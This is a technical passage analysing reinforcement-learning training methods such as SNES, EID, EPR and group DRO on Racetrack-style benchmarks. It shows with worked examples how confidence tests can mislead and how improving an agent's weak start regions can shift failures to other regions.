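Belzner and Wirsing also compared SNES with a variant that replaces the confidence with the share of satisfying episodes. In Particle Dance, the variant was safer than required and earned lower returns. They present this as evidence for the value of measuring confidence, but the two formulas also weight safety differently. If 87% of 10,000 episodes satisfy the rule, λ is almost 1 in SNES but only (0.87 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 0.13 in the variant. The variant would therefore be more cautious even if both methods were given the exact probability.

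The confidence that SNES calculates during training is not a valid test of the current policy, because s and v include every episode since training began. Suppose 90% of the first 30,000 episodes satisfy the rule, and then the policy suddenly worsens and satisfies it only 60% of the time. The calculated confidence would stay above 98% for more than 5,000 further episodes. In Obstacle Run, early failures instead made the confidence too low. Belzner and Wirsing warn that estimates made during learning need careful interpretation, and they use separate tests to verify the frozen policy.

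Repeated checking can push the rate of false results in those separate tests above the intended limit of 2%. The tests recalculate the confidence after every run and stop as soon as it reaches 98% in either direction. A policy that satisfies the rule with a probability of 0.84, just below the requirement, has a 1.5% chance of passing with 24 successes in a row. If it doesn't, it can still pass with 35 successes in 36 runs, which raises its total chance of passing to 2.4%, and later checks raise it further.

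SNES pushes the true probabilities of its policies towards 0.85, because extra safety reduces return, and mistakes are most likely near that value. The 2% would hold on average if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the method assumes at the start. Most policies would then be far from 0.85 and easy to judge. A confidence sequence would keep the chance of a false pass below 2% for every inadequate policy, but it would require at least 49 successes in a row instead of 24.

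SNES has no rule for ending training, which Belzner and Wirsing list as a limitation. They suggest adding the desired return as a requirement, so that training could stop once the agent meets all requirements with enough confidence. Even then, the safety requirement would apply only to the average over episodes. An agent that always violates the safety rule from a tenth of its start states and never from the others satisfies it in 90% of episodes, more than the 85% required in Particle Dance. To protect the worst region, SNES would need a separate requirement and violation count for each region.

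## Whether the worst region improves or the failures move

A separate success requirement for each region would reveal when a training method improves one region but makes another worse. An average over regions can hide this, as can several measures that seem stricter.

### Measuring the worst region

Suppose a task has three regions, and the policy reaches the goal from them with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The table shows two possible results of extra training in the third region.

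| | Before | Displaced failure | Broad improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Region 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Region 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Average of the two worst regions | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Worst-region success | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest loss in any region | – | 0.45 | 0.10 |

In the "displaced failure" column, the average, the variance, the average of the two worst regions and worst-region success all improve, even though the second region loses half its success. In the "broad improvement" column, the weakest region gains 0.30 and no region loses more than 0.10.

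The summary measures don't show the difference because they leave out which region each value belongs to. Sorted from highest to lowest, the values are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 before training and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45 after the displacement, so only the lowest seems to have changed. Averaging over a worst fraction, such as the worst 5% of cells, depends less on one unlucky estimate than worst-region success does, but it has the same weakness. Finding where success was lost requires comparing each region's success before and after training.

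The displaced failure is a small gain if only the lowest value counts, but its location matters if the agent starts in some regions more often than in others. If 80% of episodes in use start in region 2 and 10% in each of the others, the overall success rate falls from 86% to 55%. Known weaknesses are also easier to manage. An operator who knows that the agent fails in region 3 can keep it out of there, but this no longer helps once the failures have moved to region 2.

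Even without evaluation stages, training makes some regions worse, as it did on Barto-big between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes. If we compared a policy only with its earlier version, we would wrongly attribute such losses to the evaluation stages. A better baseline for the change in each region is an agent that continued ordinary training from the same point for the same number of episodes.

Small losses in such a comparison may be due to chance. With 738 runs per cell for each policy, an apparent loss in one of Maze's 606 cells is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 0.06 at a goal probability of 0.9, or about 0.10 at 0.5. These figures use the normal approximation and allow for testing all the cells at once. With the 26,492 runs per cell in Meerkamp's final tests, even a loss of 0.02 would be unlikely to be due to chance.

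### The premises behind evaluation stages

The case for evaluation stages depends on six premises:

- The tested states reveal the weak regions.
- The estimates stay valid long enough to guide training.
- The weak regions can improve.
- More training from the weak regions improves them.
- The tested start states cover those that the agent will meet in use.
- The other regions do not suffer.

A test from a standstill may miss a weakness that appears only at speed. Meerkamp acknowledges that his method assumes a correlation between a cell's goal probability and the quality of the policy in all the states between that cell and the goal. This is less of a problem in Racetrack if every episode in use starts at a standstill on a tested cell, because any mistake at speed that causes a crash then also lowers the goal probability of the starting cell. The premise is much weaker in MiniGrid, where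 one state represents millions.

A policy can change substantially between evaluations, so the estimates may become outdated and training may concentrate on a region that is no longer weak. Meerkamp argues that individual estimates matter little because the replay buffer keeps all episodes from the refinement phase. Errors average out over many evaluations, and the buffer gradually fills with episodes in proportion to how difficult each region has been.

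This reply suggests that some displaced failures could correct themselves. In the example, EID with c = 0.2 gives region 3 about 59% of the episodes before the displacement and region 2 about 58% after it. If the failures keep moving back and forth, each of the two regions contributes about 40% of the buffer in the long run, and the agent keeps training on both. Algorithms without a replay buffer, such as A2C, lack this protection.

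Extra episodes in a weak region help only if the agent can still improve there. Noise may already limit success, as it does in the shortcut of Narrow Alley, and then the extra episodes are wasted. Meerkamp points out that the waste did little harm there, even though the agent sampled the shortcut very heavily, because the rest of the map was easy. The waste would matter more on a map that is difficult everywhere, because other regions would need those episodes. Regret would then be a better guide than low success to where the agent should train.

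Whether more training from a weak region improves the agent's performance there depends on the learning algorithm as well as the region. An agent that always fails from a region may only collect more examples of failure. Its real weakness may also lie further along the route, where extra starts from the region add little new experience. The large gains on Narrow Alley and Maze answer these objections for those maps, but not for A2C, which still failed from most of Maze.

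If the tested start states do not cover those met in use, good results on every tested state are little evidence about the missing ones. State restoration addresses this by adding states from earlier episodes, although it can only add states that the agent has reached. The tests may also include states that never occur in use. Meerkamp admits that the dead end on River is irrelevant to a car that only starts on the starting line, but he includes it because he wants an agent that can drive from anywhere. For someone who doesn't need that, training in the dead end could make the agent less successful from the starting line.

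The most important premise for displaced failure is that training on one region does not make the agent worse in the others. It may not hold, because one network controls every region, and training it for one can damage its behaviour in another. The constant c and the replay buffer reduce this risk by keeping some training in regions where the agent already does well, but neither limits how far success in a region can fall.

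### Why a gain in one region can cause a loss in another

If the agent observes the complete state, the task itself does not force a trade-off between regions. In a finite MDP, one policy can achieve the highest possible return from every state, and one policy can likewise maximize the probability of reaching the goal from every state. A policy stored as a table has a separate entry for each state, so choosing a better action in one state never requires a worse action in another. If two states look identical to the agent, however, it must treat them alike, and the best action in one may be wrong in the other.

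Racetrack meets this condition because the network's 15 inputs include the car's position and velocity, so the losses must come from how the agent learns. One cause is the limited number of episodes. In the three-region example, EID raises region 3's share of them from 33% to 59% and lowers region 1's from 33% to 19%. If region 1 still needed practice, the agent would improve there more slowly than under ordinary training.

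Another possible cause is the size of the network. With 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs, Meerkamp's network has 5,769 parameters. Gros and colleagues count up to 155,136 states on Maze, which makes almost 1.4 million Q-values, or about 240 per parameter. The network may still be large enough, because many of these states are unreachable and it only has to give the best action the highest value. Training larger networks would show whether size matters, but Meerkamp considered experiments with the network's structure outside the scope of his thesis.

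The third cause is interference, which means that an update for one state also changes the network's output for others. For a small update in state s, the change in another state s′ is approximately

ΔQ(s′, a) ≈ η · δ · ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a)

where η is the learning rate, δ is the target minus the network's estimate, and ∇Q shows how the output depends on each weight. The product of the two gradients is large if both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero if they depend on different weights.

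Suppose an update after a crash in the weak region lowers the value of turning left by 4 points. In a similar state in a strong region, the network values turning left at 72 and turning right at 71. If the update has half the effect there, the value of turning left falls to 70, and the agent turns right instead. This does little harm if turning right is almost as good, but the true values may be further apart than the network's estimates. Frequent episodes from the strong region would soon correct the mistake, but EID starts fewer of them there.

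Müller explains that a slight change in Q-values can drastically change the policy, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO change action probabilities smoothly. PPO may therefore move failures to other regions less suddenly, although, like A2C, it has no replay buffer to preserve experience from regions where the agent already performs well.

### Forgetting within a single task

Research on forgetting often studies agents that learn one task after another. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) trained a network on several Atari games in sequence. Their method estimates which weights matter most to the earlier games and penalises changes to them. In an evaluation stage, the same penalty could protect the weights that matter in regions where the agent already does well, but it would also make the network slower to correct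 mistakes there.

Meerkamp doubts that this research explains why his agents trained without discounting collapsed, because they had no second task to learn. But forgetting can happen within one task. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues found that learning one segment of a game often increased the network's prediction errors in others. Some agents stopped improving because the network could not learn the next segment without damaging the policy needed to reach that segment.

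When the researchers gave the later segment to a new network and left the original unchanged, the combined system made further progress. This is evidence that interference had held the agents back, because the new network faced the same game but could not damage what the first had learned.

The same idea offers a simple remedy for displaced failure. In the three-region example, the designer could save the networks from before and after the extra training, then use the old one for episodes that start in region 2 and the new one for region 3. If the chosen network controls the whole episode, the goal probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, with no further training. Racetrack networks are small enough to store several easily. The designer would need to test the final choices with fresh runs, and the agent would have to recognise its start region. The remedy does not help where every saved network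 performs badly.

### What restart distributions can guarantee

Sham Kakade and John Langford studied the choice of training start states in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They distinguish D, the distribution of start states when the agent is in use, from μ, the restart distribution used in training. If training uses only D, the agent may learn little about states it rarely visits but a better policy would visit often. A more even μ gives it experience in those states.

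Their analysis leads to a bound on how far the current policy is from the best one:

V*(D) − V(D) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² · maxₛ d*(s) / μ(s)

V*(D) and V(D) are the expected returns of the best possible policy and the current one. d*(s) is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the best policy spends in state s when episodes start from D. ε measures how much the current policy could gain on average by choosing a better action for one step in the states it visits when episodes start from μ.

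The proof first writes the gap in return between the best policy and the current one as a sum over the states the best policy visits. Each state contributes the advantage of the best policy's action over the current policy's. Training makes this advantage small only on average over the states it covers, so the proof then multiplies that average by the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state to how often training starts there.

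Under EID, extra starts therefore strengthen the guarantee for weak regions and weaken it for strong ones. With c = 0.2 and equally likely regions, no region's share of starts can fall below a sixth of its original value, so for the same ε the ratio for a strong region can grow at most sixfold. Without c, a region with perfect test results has a share of zero, and the bound gives no information about policies that need to pass through its states.

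The bound is more useful for comparing start distributions than for predicting success. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even a tiny ε allows a large gap. In Racetrack, the ratio also divides by zero, because every original start state has zero velocity while the best policy spends most of its time moving. A tighter version of the bound avoids this by counting all the states that training episodes pass through. RARE's restored states also help because they add moving states to μ.

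Kakade and Langford also explain why an ordinary update can make a policy worse. If the estimated state values are wrong by at most e, choosing the actions that look best can lower the return from some state by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, an error of one point allows a loss of 198 points, which is more than the difference between crashing and reaching the goal in Racetrack. Actual losses are usually much smaller, but accurate estimates alone do almost nothing to guarantee that.

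Their own algorithm, conservative policy iteration, limits the damage by changing the policy gradually. At each step, the updated policy follows a newly learned policy with a small probability and the old one otherwise. If this probability is small enough and the newly learned policy has a large enough average advantage, the average return over μ improves. The guarantee does not cover each region separately, so a gain in one could still outweigh a loss in another.

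### Training for the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues train supervised models by dividing the training data into groups and minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. One of their tasks is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so an ordinary network can achieve high average accuracy by relying on the background but fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

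Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives each group a weight qᵢ and updates it by

qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(η · lossᵢ)

before rescaling the weights to add up to one. Here η controls how fast they change. The network then learns from each group according to its weight. Groups with high losses gain weight at every update, so the worst one eventually dominates until it improves or another becomes worse.

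EID's weights also favour weak regions, but they do not build up over time. If two regions have failure probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, EID with c = 0.2 gives the weaker one 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as many episodes, however long the difference lasts. Under group DRO with η = 1 and equal initial weights, the ratio is 1.6 after one update and 148 after ten if the failure probabilities stay the same.

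The two methods therefore pursue different goals. Suppose all regions are equally likely, the agent directly maximises the measure used in the evaluation, and EID updates its weights continuously. A weight of 1 − E + c for each region then has the same effect as minimising

½ · Σᵢ (1 − E(Jᵢ) + c)²

because the slope of each squared term is proportional to that weight. Under these assumptions, EID minimises a sum of squares, which penalises large failures more than small ones but still allows many small losses to outweigh one large gain.

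Suppose one region has a goal probability of 0.40 and 99 others have 0.95. A new policy would raise the weakest region to 0.50 but lower the others to 0.93. This change is an improvement under group DRO, because worst-region success rises, but not under EID's implied objective, because the sum of squares, without the factor of ½, rises from 6.8 to 7.7. EID may be the more sensible choice here, since the average goal probability falls from 0.94 to 0.93, but it does not maximise worst-region success.

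In practice, EID keeps its weights fixed for thousands of episodes, and this can itself move the failures around. Imagine a network that can learn only three policies for a task with two regions:

| Policy | Region 1 | Region 2 | Worst-region success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in region 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Specialist in region 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Compromise | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

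If the agent is the region 1 specialist, EID starts 75% of episodes in region 2. With these shares, the region 2 specialist has the highest weighted average, 0.83, against 0.65 for the compromise. If training lasts long enough for the agent to learn that policy, the shares reverse at the next evaluation and training moves the agent back toward the region 1 policy. No fixed shares would make the compromise the best choice, because even with 50% of episodes in each region, the specialists average 0.70.

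The sum of squares is slightly lower for the compromise than for either specialist (0.61 compared with 0.63), so frequent small adjustments could settle on the compromise. Long intervals between evaluations may therefore cause failures to move, as well as delay their discovery. Real networks can learn many policies between these extremes. An experiment that varied the interval would show how much it affects where failures occur.

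Group DRO keeps adding weight to the worst region even if that region cannot improve, as in the middle of the Narrow Alley shortcut. Using regret as the loss would avoid this if the best achievable success were known. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks able to fit all their training data needed strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely they fit the data. With it, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over ordinary training while average accuracy stayed high. Overfitting is probably less of a problem in a simulator that can produce new episodes, but the Saarland studies do not include group DRO in their comparisons.

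### Signs of displacement in the published results

The Saarland studies report neither worst-region success nor the change in every region, so their evidence on displacement is indirect. Meerkamp's thesis is the most useful because it gives average goal probabilities both for the whole map and for the difficult cells. From these, one can calculate how large the difficult area would have to be for the remaining cells to have become worse on average. This break-even share is

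(change over all cells) / (change in the difficult cells)

On Maze, for example, EID raised average success by 5.9 points over all cells and by 26.7 points over the difficult cells, compared with ordinary training. If the difficult cells make up about 22% of the map, their gain accounts for the whole improvement. If they make up more, average success in the other cells must have fallen.

| Map | Break-even share with EID | Break-even share with EID and EPR |
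|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | Below 0% | 14% |
| Ring | 16% | 5% |
| Narrow Alley | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| River | 22% | 17% |
| Maze | 22% | 20% |

The negative value for EID on Barto-big reflects the very small average loss outside the difficult cells of that map.

On Narrow Alley, the best possible policy averages 79.78% in the difficult area and 99.43% over the whole map. Since the other cells cannot exceed 100%, the difficult cells make up at most 2.8% of the map. EID's break-even share is almost exactly the same, so EID gained 41 points in the shortcut while the other cells lost at most about 0.01 points on average.

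The combined method probably made the agent slightly worse outside the difficult cells on this map. If the difficult cells make up the full 2.8%, the other cells lost about 0.2 points on average. That loss is minor if it is spread across all of them, but after one of the ten training runs, the agent never reached the goal from two easy cells.

Comparing the two new methods gives a clearer sign of displacement. Adding EPR to EID raised the average of the difficult cells by 1.3 points on Narrow Alley and 2.3 on River, but lowered the average over the whole map by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The average of the remaining cells must therefore have fallen on both maps. Chance could also explain some of these differences.

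The variance between cells does not reveal these losses. On Narrow Alley, the standard deviation was 12.4 percentage points with ordinary training, 4.7 with EID and 4.6 with the combined method. The combined method did best by this measure, even though it produced the two complete failures. The best possible policy has a standard deviation of 4.0 points because some cells are unavoidably more dangerous, so a lower value would require worse performance somewhere.

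On Ring, the combined method had a lower standard deviation than EID (4.2 points versus 4.4), but its averages were also lower, both in the difficult cells and over the whole map. The standard deviation was probably lower partly because strong cells, such as those on the upper diagonal, got worse.

Müller's heat maps of Maze look more favourable. They compare one agent trained with EID and one trained with ordinary deep Q-learning, each started from cells all over the map. The EID agent performed much better on the right-hand side, where the ordinary agent was weak, and its average goal probability was 72%, compared with 62% for the ordinary agent. A gain this large leaves less room for large losses elsewhere, but a single pair of agents cannot show how often individual cells become worse.

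Müller also reports that an agent with ordinary prioritised replay trained very heavily on the upper left of Maze and did well only there. Its average return over the map was 0, while an agent with EPR spread its training more evenly and averaged 47. Prediction errors had directed the first agent's training, so using evaluation results can sometimes prevent this kind of imbalance, though it might cause one in other cases.

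RARE would need little extra work to measure whether failures move, because its regret estimate already compares current results with earlier ones. The largest drop in results at each stage would be a useful warning if RARE compared results from the same state, not from neighbouring states. RARE would also have to keep a fixed set of test states, because it replaces much of its archive during training and could otherwise discard the states where the agent has become worse.
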